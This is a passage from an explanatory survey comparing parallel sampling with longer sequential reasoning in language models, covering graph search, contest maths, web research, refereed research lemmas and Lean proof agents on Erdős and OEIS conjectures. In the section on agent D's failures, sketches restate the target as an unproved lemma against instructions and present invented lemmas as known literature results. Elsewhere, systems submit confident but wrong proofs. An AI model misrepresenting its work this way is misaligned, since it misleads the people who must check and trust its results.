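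That example is a little unfair to short chains, which can't reach the other end. Bridge graphs are a harder test. A bridge graph is a row of d intersections with two paths between each intersection and the next, a short one of length l and a long one of length 2l. The paths look alike at the start, so a solver has to walk along one to find out which it is. A run that can cover only the length of the shortest route, l·d, has to choose correctly at every intersection. The probability of this is at most 1 in 2^d, or about one in a million for 20 intersections. A run three times as long always succeeds, because it has enough length to turn back at every intersection.

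Mirtaheri and colleagues prove a more general version for solvers that start at s and follow links. For any δ between 0 and 1:

- a run of (1 + δ)·2ld questions can succeed with a chance of at least 1 − exp(−dδ²/2);
- a run of at most (1 − δ)·1.5ld questions succeeds with a chance of at most 1/2 + exp(−3dδ²/4).

So even runs somewhat longer than the shortest route beat a coin flip only by a margin that shrinks exponentially with d, and majority voting needs exponentially many of them. A single long run has the same advantage as Simon's thief. Each intersection it reaches is visible progress, which it keeps even if it later takes a wrong turn.

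They also trained small language models from scratch on bridge graphs with up to five intersections, where each intersection also had a dead end. Each model learned to imitate one way of writing out a search. On the largest graphs, a model trained to write only the shortest route never produced a valid one. A model trained to write only the final route from a systematic search succeeded 11.16% of the time. A model trained to list every node that the search visited, including wrong turns, succeeded every time. All three had the same amount of training text.

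The shortest-route model couldn't identify the short branch, so in effect it chose at random. Its chance of success was about 1/(3 × 4^(d − 1)), or one in 768 for d = 5. On smaller graphs, Mirtaheri and colleagues made many attempts with the short-chain models and used a program to pick out any valid route. The success rate rose as the pass@k formula predicts. By that formula, 95% accuracy at d = 5 takes about 1,770 shortest-route attempts, and each further intersection quadruples that number. This many attempts are needed even with a program that recognises valid routes perfectly, which is the best case for independent attempts.

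Three existing reasoning models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly on a smaller bridge graph. Mirtaheri and colleagues made each model keep reasoning for 4,096 tokens, cut the text off at various points and recorded the answer at each one. With fewer than about a thousand tokens, the models did little better than guessing, partly because they used many of them to describe their plan. Voting over up to 64 chains helped only once the individual chains were long enough to beat guessing.

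Mirtaheri and colleagues also used many independent attempts to train a better solver. They let the model trained on settled routes attempt 500,000 problems, then trained it further on the answers that the program had verified. After four rounds, its success rate on graphs with three intersections had risen from 21.16% to 92.02%. The training also made the model work more sequentially, lengthening its chains and reinforcing habits such as backtracking that its original training examples didn't contain.

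The task is unusual because random numbering keeps a model from guessing the route from experience with similar graphs, and because a reliable search method is certain to finish if run long enough. Work on an open conjecture has no such guarantee. The theory rests on the simplified solver, and Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that its limits apply to real models. For a fixed number of tokens, their graph experiments favoured longer chains throughout, but they add in their discussion that extra parallel chains become the better use of tokens once chains are long enough. The effect also appears outside graph problems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that voting couldn't match a chain of thought with the same number of tokens on long step-by-step tasks, though it notes that parallel sampling does well in mathematics.

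### Problems that more machines can't speed up

Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove a result about real transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. A transformer can solve every version of the connectivity task with a chain of thought of moderate length, but a majority vote over any polynomial number of very short chains can't do much better than guess on some versions. The proof relies on a widely held but unproven conjecture that very shallow computations can't solve connectivity, and a batch of very short chains plus a vote is itself a very shallow computation.

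Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they take, offers a general way to think about building on partial results. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) treat a computation as a network of operations, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. Its size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest path through the network. A computation with a million operations and a depth of 1,000 takes at least 1,000 successive rounds, however many machines share the work.

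Some problems have a method of very small depth, so many machines can solve them quickly together, but others seem to have no such method. An example is working out the output of a large circuit of logic gates, where each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it. This problem is P-complete, which means that an ordinary computer can solve it quickly, and that a highly parallel method for it would give a highly parallel method for everything an ordinary computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no highly parallel method exists for P-complete problems, and so regard them as inherently sequential, but nobody has proved it.

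Machines that share their results can solve connectivity quickly in parallel. Suppose each node has a machine that keeps a list of the nodes it knows it can reach. In every round, each machine adds the lists of all the machines on its own list. The distance covered doubles each time, so ten rounds are enough for a line of 1,000 nodes. The short chains of thought fail at this task because they can't use one another's results, so their failure is good evidence against independent attempts but not against coordinated agents.

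A long chain of thought doesn't show that a problem is deep. Xu and Sato prove that a model that writes out its reasoning can work through a network one operation at a time, in a number of steps proportional to the network's size. A large enough model that reasons in its internal state, without words, needs only as many passes as the network is deep.

The theory is only suggestive for research. It deals with families of problems that grow without limit, while a conjecture is a single problem. It also assumes that the number of machines grows only moderately with the size of the problem. With unlimited machines, one of them would find any proof immediately, however deep. Nobody knows the depth of a discovery in advance, and it may be unclear even afterwards, because the route people took may be much longer than the shortest one.

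### Dead ends and chains that can't recover

So far, we have assumed that a line of work always reaches the goal if it goes on long enough. Suppose instead that 90% of starting directions are dead ends, and that a solver can't tell when it is in one. A single line of work then has at most a 10% chance of success, even with unlimited time. If seven lines start in different directions, the chance that at least one avoids a dead end is 52% (1 − 0.9^7).

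Language models do seem to get stuck in this way. *ParaThinker* (2025) attributes the limited gains from giving a single chain more tokens to what it calls "Tunnel Vision". Rance and colleagues found that models that build on their earlier answers tend to return to the same ones, which the researchers call attractors.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a more extreme case, "complete fatigue", in which a chain that fails at its first step has no chance at any later one. If the first step succeeds with chance r, a single chain succeeds with chance r however long it runs, while the success of parallel chains follows the pass@k formula. The best plan is then to spend the whole budget on separate starts. They offer this as a teaching example and don't measure how often it happens. They find that a single chain is the best use of a fixed number of tokens when q is constant, and the example shows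 how much that result depends on q staying constant.

Fatigue and dead ends lead to the same formula but need different remedies. With fatigue, the chain's record of its own failures is muddled, and a fresh model instance given only the verified steps could continue the work. In a dead end, the verified steps are true but lead nowhere, so a fresh instance given them is stuck too, and only a new direction helps.

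Long chains also take more computing per token. A model attends to everything it has already written each time it produces a new token, so at great length the computing for a chain grows with the square of its length. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues calculate that branching b ways at every step then produces about √b times as many tokens for the same computing. If each try has a tiny chance of success, this multiplies the chance of completing m steps by about b^(m/2), which is 32 for four branches and five steps. If nearly every try succeeds, the extra branches are wasted and a single chain does better. Branching still requires a check after every step to choose which branch to continue.

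### How many lines to run

The dead-end example shows when several long lines are the best choice. The problem again has five steps, a 10% chance of success per try and perfect step checks, and we again assume that 90% of directions are dead ends. The solver has 700 tries to divide among lines that start in different directions.

| Lines | Tries per line | Chance that at least one line finishes |
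|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 10% |
| 7 | 100 | 51% |
| 10 | 70 | 58% |
| 14 | 50 | 56% |
| 20 | 35 | 42% |
| 70 | 10 | 1% |
| 140 | 5 | 0.01% |

A single line and 140 short lines both do badly. The single line wastes most of its tries, because a good direction needs only 50 on average and a bad one never succeeds. The 140 short lines cover plenty of good directions, but each has to get all five steps right the first time. The best division in the table gives each line somewhat more tries than a good direction needs on average.

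A solver who could recognise a dead end would not need parallel lines, because he could drop it and try another direction, as in the theory of restarts. Parallel lines are worth the extra tries when dead ends are common and hard to recognise while pursuing them, provided the budget allows more than one full-length line. If the problem had 20 steps instead of five, a good direction would take about 200 tries on average. The same 700 tries would then allow only three lines, with about a 22% chance of success.

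## Experiments at equal cost on problems with known answers

Several groups have compared parallel and sequential work on real models, using problems with known answers and similar budgets for both, rather than relying on invented success rates, which can easily be chosen to favor either one. Sequential work does clearly better when each parallel attempt is too short for the problem, but the two do almost equally well when each attempt is long enough to finish.

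### One long chain against a vote

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, on questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and from GPQA-Diamond. The AIME is an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

In the parallel version, a model wrote three, six or nine separate chains of at most 4,096 tokens each, and the most common answer was used. In the sequential version, it wrote the same number of chains one after another. At each step it received its earlier reasoning and a prompt to look for gaps and errors in it. The limit for six chains was 24,576 tokens in both versions.

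Sequential work scored higher than parallel work in 43 of 45 comparisons, which covered five models, three tests and three budgets. It tied in one of the others and was half a point behind in the last. The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME, where Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of the problems with six sequential chains and 30.0% with six parallel ones. With six chains, the average sequential lead across the five models was 19 points on the 2024 AIME, 25 points on the 2025 AIME and only 4 points on GPQA-Diamond.

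The length cap on each chain probably explains much of that difference. A 6,000-token competition solution doesn't fit in any of the parallel chains, however many there are, but a sequential run can continue it in the next step. Solutions to four-option science questions more often fit in one chain. Mirtaheri and colleagues' short chains failed on bridge graphs for a similar reason.

Some of the margins are also less secure than they look. On the 2024 AIME, Sharma and Chopra's main results give GPT-OSS-120B 66.7% with six sequential steps and 56.7% with six parallel chains. But when they compared seven ways of combining the answers from the sequential steps, the same model never scored above 56.7% on the same test with the same number of steps, so the sequential method would at best tie with the parallel one. The two sets of results differ in the same way for the smaller GPT-OSS model but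 agree for the Qwen models. Each AIME edition has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gap is three problems.

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) compared a vote with a single chain that was actually longer. A model normally stops when it has an answer, so getting chains of a certain length means cutting some off in mid-argument and pushing others to continue, and both lower the accuracy. Aggarwal and Welleck instead trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to follow instructions such as "Think for 512 tokens", rewarding it for correct answers and penalising it for missing the requested length.

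Aggarwal and Welleck then compared one longer chain with a majority vote among shorter ones, using the same total number of tokens, on competition and olympiad maths. The vote was almost always worse. It still improved on a single short chain, in some cases by more than 10%, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't wait for a long chain. The model was tiny, and they ran the parallel side with only one random seed, so small differences between the curves mean little.

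One of their examples shows how the extra length can help. The question asks for the largest real part of an expression containing a complex number. When told to use 512 tokens, the model sets the problem up correctly but adds 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, and answers 625.6. When told to use 3,600 tokens, it gets the sum right, rechecks the square root and gives the correct answer, 540. The model used words that signal checking and self-correction about twice as frequently in its 4,096-token outputs as in its 512-token ones.

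### When a model rereads its own answers

In these experiments, longer chains mostly gave the model room to finish and check a solution. Rance and colleagues tested what happens when a model keeps working from an answer that is already complete. They used 400 olympiad questions, 39 harder contest questions and 100 small games, such as a simplified version of Go.

Rance and colleagues tested three sequential methods. In self-refine, the model criticises its last answer and then revises it. In reasoning cache, it condenses its last answer into a one-page summary and answers again from the summary. Recursive self-aggregation uses a pool of a dozen answers. Each method and the parallel baseline had 60 attempts per problem. The researchers compared the methods on coverage, which assumes a perfect checker.

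The table gives the share of problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once in 60 attempts. The rows marked "mixed" show the fix Rance and colleagues propose, in which a program picks one of three models at random for each call.

| Method | Olympiad | Harder contest | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 82.8% | 64.5% | 79.0% |
| Reasoning cache | 81.3% | 64.1% | 77.0% |
| Reasoning cache, mixed | 84.3% | 64.9% | 79.3% |
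| Self-refine | 84.3% | 62.4% | 80.7% |
| Self-refine, mixed | 86.3% | 65.0% | 77.3% |
| Self-aggregation | 80.0% | 66.7% | 79.0% |
| Self-aggregation, mixed | 87.2% | 70.0% | 81.3% |

Without mixing, the sequential methods beat independent attempts in three of nine comparisons, lost in five and tied in one, and every gap was under three points. For this model, building on earlier answers did not improve results on average.

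Rance and colleagues blame attractors, the groups of similar answers that a run rarely leaves. Across three models, three methods and three sets of problems, 53.8% of runs were in an attractor within their first four steps, with shares ranging from 23% to 89%. Settling early is harmless when the answer is correct, as it was in many attractors. But sometimes two runs on the same question settled on different answers and only one was right. From these pairs, Rance and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7% of the attractors held only wrong answers to a question that the model could have solved.

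One of the olympiad questions asks for the smallest n such that, in every convex polygon with 1,001 sides, the total length of any n diagonals is at least the total length of the rest. One run gave the correct answer, 499,000, at the first step and kept it. Another run made a different simple mistake in each of its first three answers. From the fourth answer on, it repeated a long false argument that a regular polygon is the worst case.

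The idea behind mixing models is that a second model, even a much weaker one, may not keep returning to the same wrong answer as the first. On a number theory question, GPT-OSS-120B kept returning to 17,424. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, often answered 132, which was further from the correct answer but came from a different approach. When GPT-OSS-120B was given both answers, it noticed the inconsistency, tried 263, and then reached the correct answer of 69,169. None of the models had solved this problem alone, with either parallel or sequential attempts.

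On average, mixing lowered the share of runs that were in an attractor within four steps by 21.2 percentage points and raised the share of problems solved by 3.3 points over parallel attempts. But those parallel attempts came from the same mix of strong and weak models. Against 60 independent attempts by GPT-OSS-120B alone, the average gain was just under two points. Self-aggregation, already a hybrid that develops a dozen answers side by side, gained about four points, and the other two methods gained less than one each.

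Sharma and Chopra also tested GPT-OSS-120B in their experiment, where sequential work led by up to 17 points. They limited each parallel attempt to 4,096 tokens and chose the final answer by vote. Rance and colleagues let the model reason at its usual length in every attempt and required only one right answer out of 60. These two differences probably explain most of the disagreement.

### Where independent runs have the advantage

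Independent attempts are more varied, which helps when the first choice of direction matters a lot. Even Sharma and Chopra found this variety when they asked GPT-OSS-120B for jokes. Jokes written in parallel covered a wider range of topics, though those written sequentially had a richer vocabulary.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, found parallel runs more useful in web research, where an agent answers a question by searching and reading pages. On a small version of BrowseComp, a test that needs persistent searching, voting among five independent runs raised the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from 58.3% to 65.0%, Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 56.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 53.3% to 61.7%. These tests weren't at equal cost, because they compared five runs with one, and nobody tried a single run five times as long.

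Zhou and colleagues' study of failed runs suggests that a longer run would often not have helped. They labelled each failure by the earliest mistake the agent didn't recover from. On BrowseComp, about 78% of the failed runs went wrong while the agent was choosing what to look for. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, around 6% did, and more went wrong later, when the agent put its findings together.

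The searches differed in the same way. Zhou and colleagues measured how much the queries of five runs on the same question overlapped, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). On BrowseComp, the overlap fell from 0.53 in the first round of searching to 0.16 in the third. On GAIA and a third test, it stayed above 0.54. Additional runs on BrowseComp therefore tried new searches, while runs on the other two tests tended to repeat one another's.

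The paper's own method, HypoSearch, has the agent first write down up to five different guesses. It starts a separate branch from each guess, compares the evidence the branches find, and can start another round with better guesses if that evidence isn't enough. With all three models, HypoSearch beat the five-run vote, which relies on chance to provide different starting points, and it also cost less. With Kimi K2.5 it used 132.5 searches and other tool calls per question, compared with around 205 for the vote.

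These web questions resemble the case with many dead ends. The five-run design should lose its advantage when the next step is clear, as it is for most steps on GAIA.

### What equal-token tests leave out

In Sharma and Chopra's experiment, the largest budget was 36,864 tokens per question, which a model can write in minutes. Rance and colleagues used larger budgets but no frontier models, because of cost. Most of the problems were contest or quiz questions that a good student can answer in minutes or hours with a number or a letter. All the answers were already known, so some method could solve each problem.

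The sequential methods in these tests also have no reliable check between steps. A model rereads its own text, mistakes included, with no confirmation of which parts are right. The exponential saving in the five-step example depended on a checker that confirmed each step, so a tie between 60 independent attempts and 60 revisions is weak evidence about Lean-checked work in which later steps rest on proven ones. The tie does suggest that asking a model to recheck its answer isn't a good substitute for such a checker.

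These experiments often choose an answer by vote, which puts parallel attempts at a disadvantage, and a researcher with a good checker would never use a vote. A fair test of the strongest case for parallel attempts needs a checker, and the result depends on how good that checker is.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and a checker accepts every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts all 100 correct ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. So only 100 of the 1,099 accepted attempts, or about 9%, are correct.

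If p is the chance that an attempt is correct and f is the share of wrong attempts that the checker passes, the share of accepted attempts that are correct is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. A million attempts would give ten times as many correct proofs and ten times as many wrong ones that look just as good. Someone who submits the first attempt that passes will need about 91 tries on average, and the submission will be wrong ten times out of eleven. Pass@k is 63% at 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% at 10,000, but the success rate of this procedure never exceeds about 9%.

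| Chance that an attempt is correct | Correct share of accepted attempts, f = 1% | Correct share of accepted attempts, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

A checker that works very well on homework is nearly useless on a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries. Accepted answers stay trustworthy only if f, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, falls at least as fast as p, the model's success rate per attempt. This weakens the case for breadth, since large numbers of attempts are only needed when p is small. If p is zero, every accepted proof is wrong, but the accepted proofs alone don't show whether p is zero or just small.

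Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument about programming in 2024. A program can pass every test in a small test suite and still fail on inputs that the tests leave out. Trying again doesn't lower the chance that a passing program is one of these, so resampling has a maximum accuracy, however many times the model tries. Weaker models produced more of these false passes on two standard sets of Python problems. The researchers concluded that no number of attempts would let a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. They also found that the best number of attempts can be below ten if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

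Many tasks have no test suite, and later work often uses a model as the judge, which can still choose a wrong answer when a correct one is available. Zhou and colleagues tried a cheaper method, picking whichever of five runs reported the highest confidence. On BrowseComp questions, this did slightly better than voting with Qwen3.5-122B and slightly worse with the other two models.

The gains from a better search can also be lost before the final answer. Rance and colleagues' mixed models found more right answers than GPT-OSS-120B alone, but they were also more likely to abandon a right answer they had found. Their final answers improved, by about two points, only when the researchers used the weaker models mainly at the start and returned to the strongest model at the end.

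If a problem is stated correctly in Lean, checking a formal proof of it there brings f close to zero. Most research mathematics isn't written in Lean, so the only trustworthy check is for an expert to read the proof.

### Research lemmas before human referees

The best measurements of the gap between confident and correct proofs come from First Proof, a series of tests run by mathematicians. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) started the series in February 2026 with *First Proof*, which posed ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove larger ones. The mathematicians had never shared the questions publicly, and they kept the answers encrypted for a short time while people tested their models.

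The organisers ran their own trials with public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. According to the news site The Sociable, the models produced confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, and two held up under expert review.

OpenAI entered an unreleased model and did better, but its staff also misjudged the results. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first listed six solutions that he thought had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five, because the company had come to believe its proof of the second problem was wrong. Staff had consulted experts before making either list.

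We can learn little about breadth from that first round. For some problems, OpenAI's staff used their own judgement to pick the best of a few attempts, and they sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. The model was also still in training. It solved two problems at the start and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as it improved over the following days, so the gains came at least partly from changes to the model. Harvard University reports that some of the first-round solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it was hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done on its own.

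The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) reports on ten new problems from a broad range of fields. Referees read the proofs without knowing which system had written them. They rated each proof as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected (Harvard CMSA, *First Proof, Second Batch*, 2026). A proof with either of the top two grades counted as a solution.

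In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems, depending on how borderline grades are counted. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. Its main model was the same ChatGPT model, which could consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. This resembles the mixing that Rance and colleagues tried on contest problems. Using a council also costs more, so the result doesn't show that it is the better use of a fixed budget.

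Combining the results of the four systems hardly helped. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people who worked on one of the systems, counts seven problems that at least one system solved. The best system alone had solved six or seven, so the other three added at most one. The same problems were probably easy for all four systems.

The systems were also bad at recognising when they had failed. The referees received 39 of a possible 40 proofs from the four systems on the ten problems. At most five of ChatGPT-5.5 Pro's proofs were good, so it must have submitted at least four that weren't. Howlett quotes Abouzaid as saying that the systems sometimes ran up almost $1,000 in charges for a wrong answer.

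*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the referees' reports to test automatic checkers. It leaves out one of the four systems because each of that system's proofs contained so many errors. It also adds a first step to the checkers, in which a model judges whether the proof addresses the assigned problem, because a checker that only follows the argument line by line would pass a flawless proof of something else.

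The results of the third round came out on 14 October 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research*, thirty experts read anonymous submissions and scored correctness separately from exposition and attribution. A wrong proof could get a negative score, while a blank or openly partial result got zero. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's expected score only if the proof was more likely right than wrong.

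*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores of five systems on the ten problems. The organisers gave each system one attempt and 24 hours, and counted a proof as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege (built on Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 |
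| Humanize (open-weight) | 0 |

Siege submitted five proofs, three of them correct, and left five problems blank. Its score is low, but it wasted less of the referees' time than a system with three correct proofs and seven wrong ones would have.

The best result by a publicly available system rose from two solutions in February to six or seven in June and nine in October. Some of this increase may reflect the choice of problems, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third rounds because the scoring also changed. Still, solving nine of ten refereed research lemmas in a day is far beyond what any system managed in the spring. The contributors' own proofs were at most twelve pages long, so the test covers steps within research and not the years of work that connect them.

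*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* also reports a trial of its own system, Ansatz, on the ten First Proof problems, with a second language model as the grader. That model compared the final statements with the published answers and did not review the proofs. This cheaper grading can miss a wrong argument that ends in a true statement, so the grades aren't comparable with the referees'.

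Human referees check proofs reliably but slowly. In June, paid graders met for two days of intensive reviewing to do work that often takes a journal half a year or more. In October, the thirty experts had at most 50 submissions to read, with two or three referees on each. They would have had 5,000 if every system had submitted its hundred most promising proofs of each problem.

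## Controlled comparisons on open problems and long research tasks

The First Proof scores depend on both the strength of a system's model and how the system uses its computing power. Other groups have varied the search design while keeping the problems, and often the model, fixed. They used unproved conjectures and research tasks that take an agent hours.

### Four agents on the same Erdős problems

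*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. The system has four versions, A to D. Each starts from a Lean file that states the problem, with a placeholder where the proof should go, and uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the proof.

Agent A is a set of independent provers. Each prover edits its file, receives the compiler's error messages after every edit, and tries again. If a session ends with gaps still in the proof, the prover records its findings in a comment in the file, and a new session continues from there. Each prover therefore works sequentially but has no access to the others' files. When one prover finishes a proof, the others stop.

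Agent B adds a tool called AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that learned through trial and error to prove olympiad problems in Lean. A prover can send AlphaProof a gap in a proof, and it returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.

Agent C has ten provers that share their work. They draw on a common pool of "sketches", which are partial proofs that compile but still contain gaps. Lean can't tell which of two unfinished proofs is closer to success, so a cheaper model ranks the sketches, seven at a time, by how plausible, clear and novel they are. The rankings become Elo ratings like those of chess players. A prover then picks a sketch to continue, mostly by this score:

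q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1),

where q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is the number of times provers have already started from it, and V is the total number of starts. After 100 starts, an untried sketch gets a bonus of 2 and one with nine starts gets 0.2, so provers try every highly rated sketch before they return to a favourite. Only the 64 best sketches compete. The ratings are an attempt to supply the measure of partial progress that Tao said mathematicians lack.

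Agent D combines the shared pool with AlphaProof. It also stores every gap AlphaProof has closed, so no prover has to close it again.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353 Erdős problems that were in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems in Lean, in early February 2026. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine are parts of problem 12, in which Erdős and András Sárközy asked in 1970 how dense an infinite set of whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger members.

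Agent D built the set from blocks of numbers, with very large gaps between blocks. Within a block, the numbers are so close together that the sum of two larger ones is always between 2 and 2.2 times the smallest, so the smallest can't divide it. Each block also has its own prime. Every number in the block is a multiple of that prime, and every number in a later block leaves remainder 1 when divided by it. Sums that involve later blocks therefore leave remainder 1 or 2, so the smallest number can't divide them either. After the team published the proofs, someone pointed out that a small change to the construction in the 1970 paper would have answered both questions, so the solution was close to what people already knew, even though the problem had been open for 56 years.

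### Where sharing paid off

Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the nine solved problems to all four agents. Agent A, the simplest, solved all nine too. For each problem they ran agents C and D ten times, with ten provers per run, and made 100 single-prover attempts with agents A and B. They sorted the 100 attempts into groups of one, three, six or ten, and counted a group as successful if any attempt found a proof. On each problem's curve, the solve rate and average cost both rise with group size, and the curve flattens as the pass@k formula predicts.

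The table summarises the six problems in the main comparison.

| Erdős problem | Subject | A against B | D against A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | Sets in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones | About equal | D about half as cost-efficient |
| 12(ii) | A denser version of the same | B more efficient | D about half as cost-efficient |
| 26, variant | Density of shifted sets | About equal | D about half as cost-efficient |
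| 125 | Sums of numbers with only the digits 0 and 1 in bases 3 and 4 | B more efficient | D 2 to 5 times cheaper |
| 138, variant | Gaps between van der Waerden numbers, which concern patterns in coloured numbers | About equal | D 2 to 5 times cheaper |
| 152 | Sums of sets in which no two pairs have the same sum | About equal | D about half as cost-efficient |

These costs leave out AlphaProof, which adds about $60 per problem and, according to Tsoukalas and colleagues, doesn't change the outcomes beyond the margin of error.

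Problem 125 shows how keeping partial results can help. The question is whether the sums of such base-3 and base-4 numbers make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets. They don't. In an example run, the prover gave AlphaProof its main claim and some supporting lemmas. AlphaProof proved the lemmas but not the main claim. The prover then split off two smaller claims, one about places where a power of 3 nearly equals a power of 4 and one about the gaps between sums there. AlphaProof proved both, and then the main claim. This resembles the m-step model, in which a checker that confirms each step saves a solver from repeating the whole argument.

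On problem 138, AlphaProof made little difference to independent provers, so agent D's advantage probably came from sharing sketches. That advantage depended on having several provers, since the full system did worse than agent A's plain loop when only one prover drew on the pool. With three or six provers, the full system did no better than with ten on the hardest problems but cost less on the easier ones.

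More attempts did not make up for a weaker model. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran 100 attempts per problem with agent A for 24 hours, using Gemini 3.0 Flash and then Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Neither model solved any of the nine problems, and neither did AlphaProof on its own. A better model did solve these problems while writing to the same kind of file and getting the same error messages, so this is a cleaner test than failure on a problem that nobody has solved.

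### What choosing solved problems does

The nine problems are the ones that agent D had already solved, and nobody ran agent A on the other 344. Agent A could therefore match D's score but not beat it, even if it could have solved problems that D missed, so nine out of nine is a stronger result for independent provers than it looks. The selection also favors agent D in the cost curves, which might look different on a set of problems that agent A had solved.

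The selection has the opposite effect on claims about open problems in general. Every problem in the comparison has a proof that these systems can find, so more spending is bound to look worthwhile. The systems found no proof for about 97% of the problems on the original list, and the curves don't show what a hundred more attempts on those problems would achieve.

Tsoukalas and colleagues averaged cost only over successful groups of attempts, counting the total spent on all attempts in a group until one succeeded. Suppose a design succeeds in one run out of five, costing $200 when it succeeds and $500 when it fails. Its cost by this measure is $200, but a buyer would pay for four failures on average before getting a proof, or $2,200 in all. They acknowledge that their figures leave out the cost of finding out which problems were tractable. If each of the 353 problems had cost $300, the sweep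 would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem.

When agent D failed, its highest-rated sketches often put the whole problem into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even though the agent had been instructed not to do this. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the agent had invented but described as known results in the literature. A population of provers can't build on partial results like these, however large it is. The final check in Lean kept these sketches from counting as proofs, but it didn't help choose which sketches to develop.

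### Spending more on one run

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried agent D on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database. It proved 44, or 9%. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) turned the same 492 conjectures into a benchmark at Epoch AI. His agent is much simpler. It runs one model in a loop, with a command line, a text editor, Lean, some mathematical software and a display of its remaining budget. It has to prove each conjecture or its negation.

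With one run per conjecture and a $50 limit, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Adamczewski also ran a random subset of 100 conjectures with a $200 limit, of which Claude Fable 5 resolved 44%, GPT-5.6 Sol 43% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 29%. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference, and neither did a more elaborate agent with subagents and persistent memory.

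The simple loop resolved more than three times as many conjectures as agent D, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design. The difference may come from the models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tsoukalas and colleagues also had people check that the Lean versions of their 44 conjectures matched the originals. Adamczewski used the whole set without further checks, and a misstated conjecture is usually easier to settle than the real one.

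Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. Gemini chose them partly because they weren't famous, and the OEIS entries for 47% of them list no links or references. Some needed mostly computation. For example, Zhi-Wei Sun, who proposed 37% of the set, conjectured in 2013 that a certain quantity for the number n is always less than twice the n-th prime minus 2. A model disproved this for $56 by showing that at n = 550,172 the quantity is at least 17,135,927 and the limit is at most 17,135,926.

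The share of conjectures resolved rises by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the money spent on each. Adamczewski saw no clear plateau up to $200. If the trend continued, a limit of $2,000 would raise the best score on the subset from 44% to about 54%. Up to 56 unresolved conjectures would each use another $1,800, so the ten new results would cost around $10,000 apiece. Even at the $50 limit, failed runs account for most of the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 spent $10 on average on each conjecture it resolved, but if its 345 failed runs all used their full $50, the total cost was about $127 per result.

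This curve doesn't show that a long run gains anything by building on its earlier work. On the trend, about 31% of the conjectures are solved by $10, 34% by $20, 41% by $100 and 44% by $200. A conjecture still unsolved at $10 has about a 0.4% chance of being solved with each further dollar, compared with about 0.05% for one still unsolved at $100. If the chance declined like this for each individual conjecture, the theory of restarts would favour stopping early and starting again. But the same decline would appear if each conjecture had its own constant chance per dollar and the easy ones were solved first, as in the curves for repeated attempts. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing one $200 run with four $50 runs on the same conjectures. Adamczewski ran each configuration once per conjecture, to compare models.

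### One longer attempt against several

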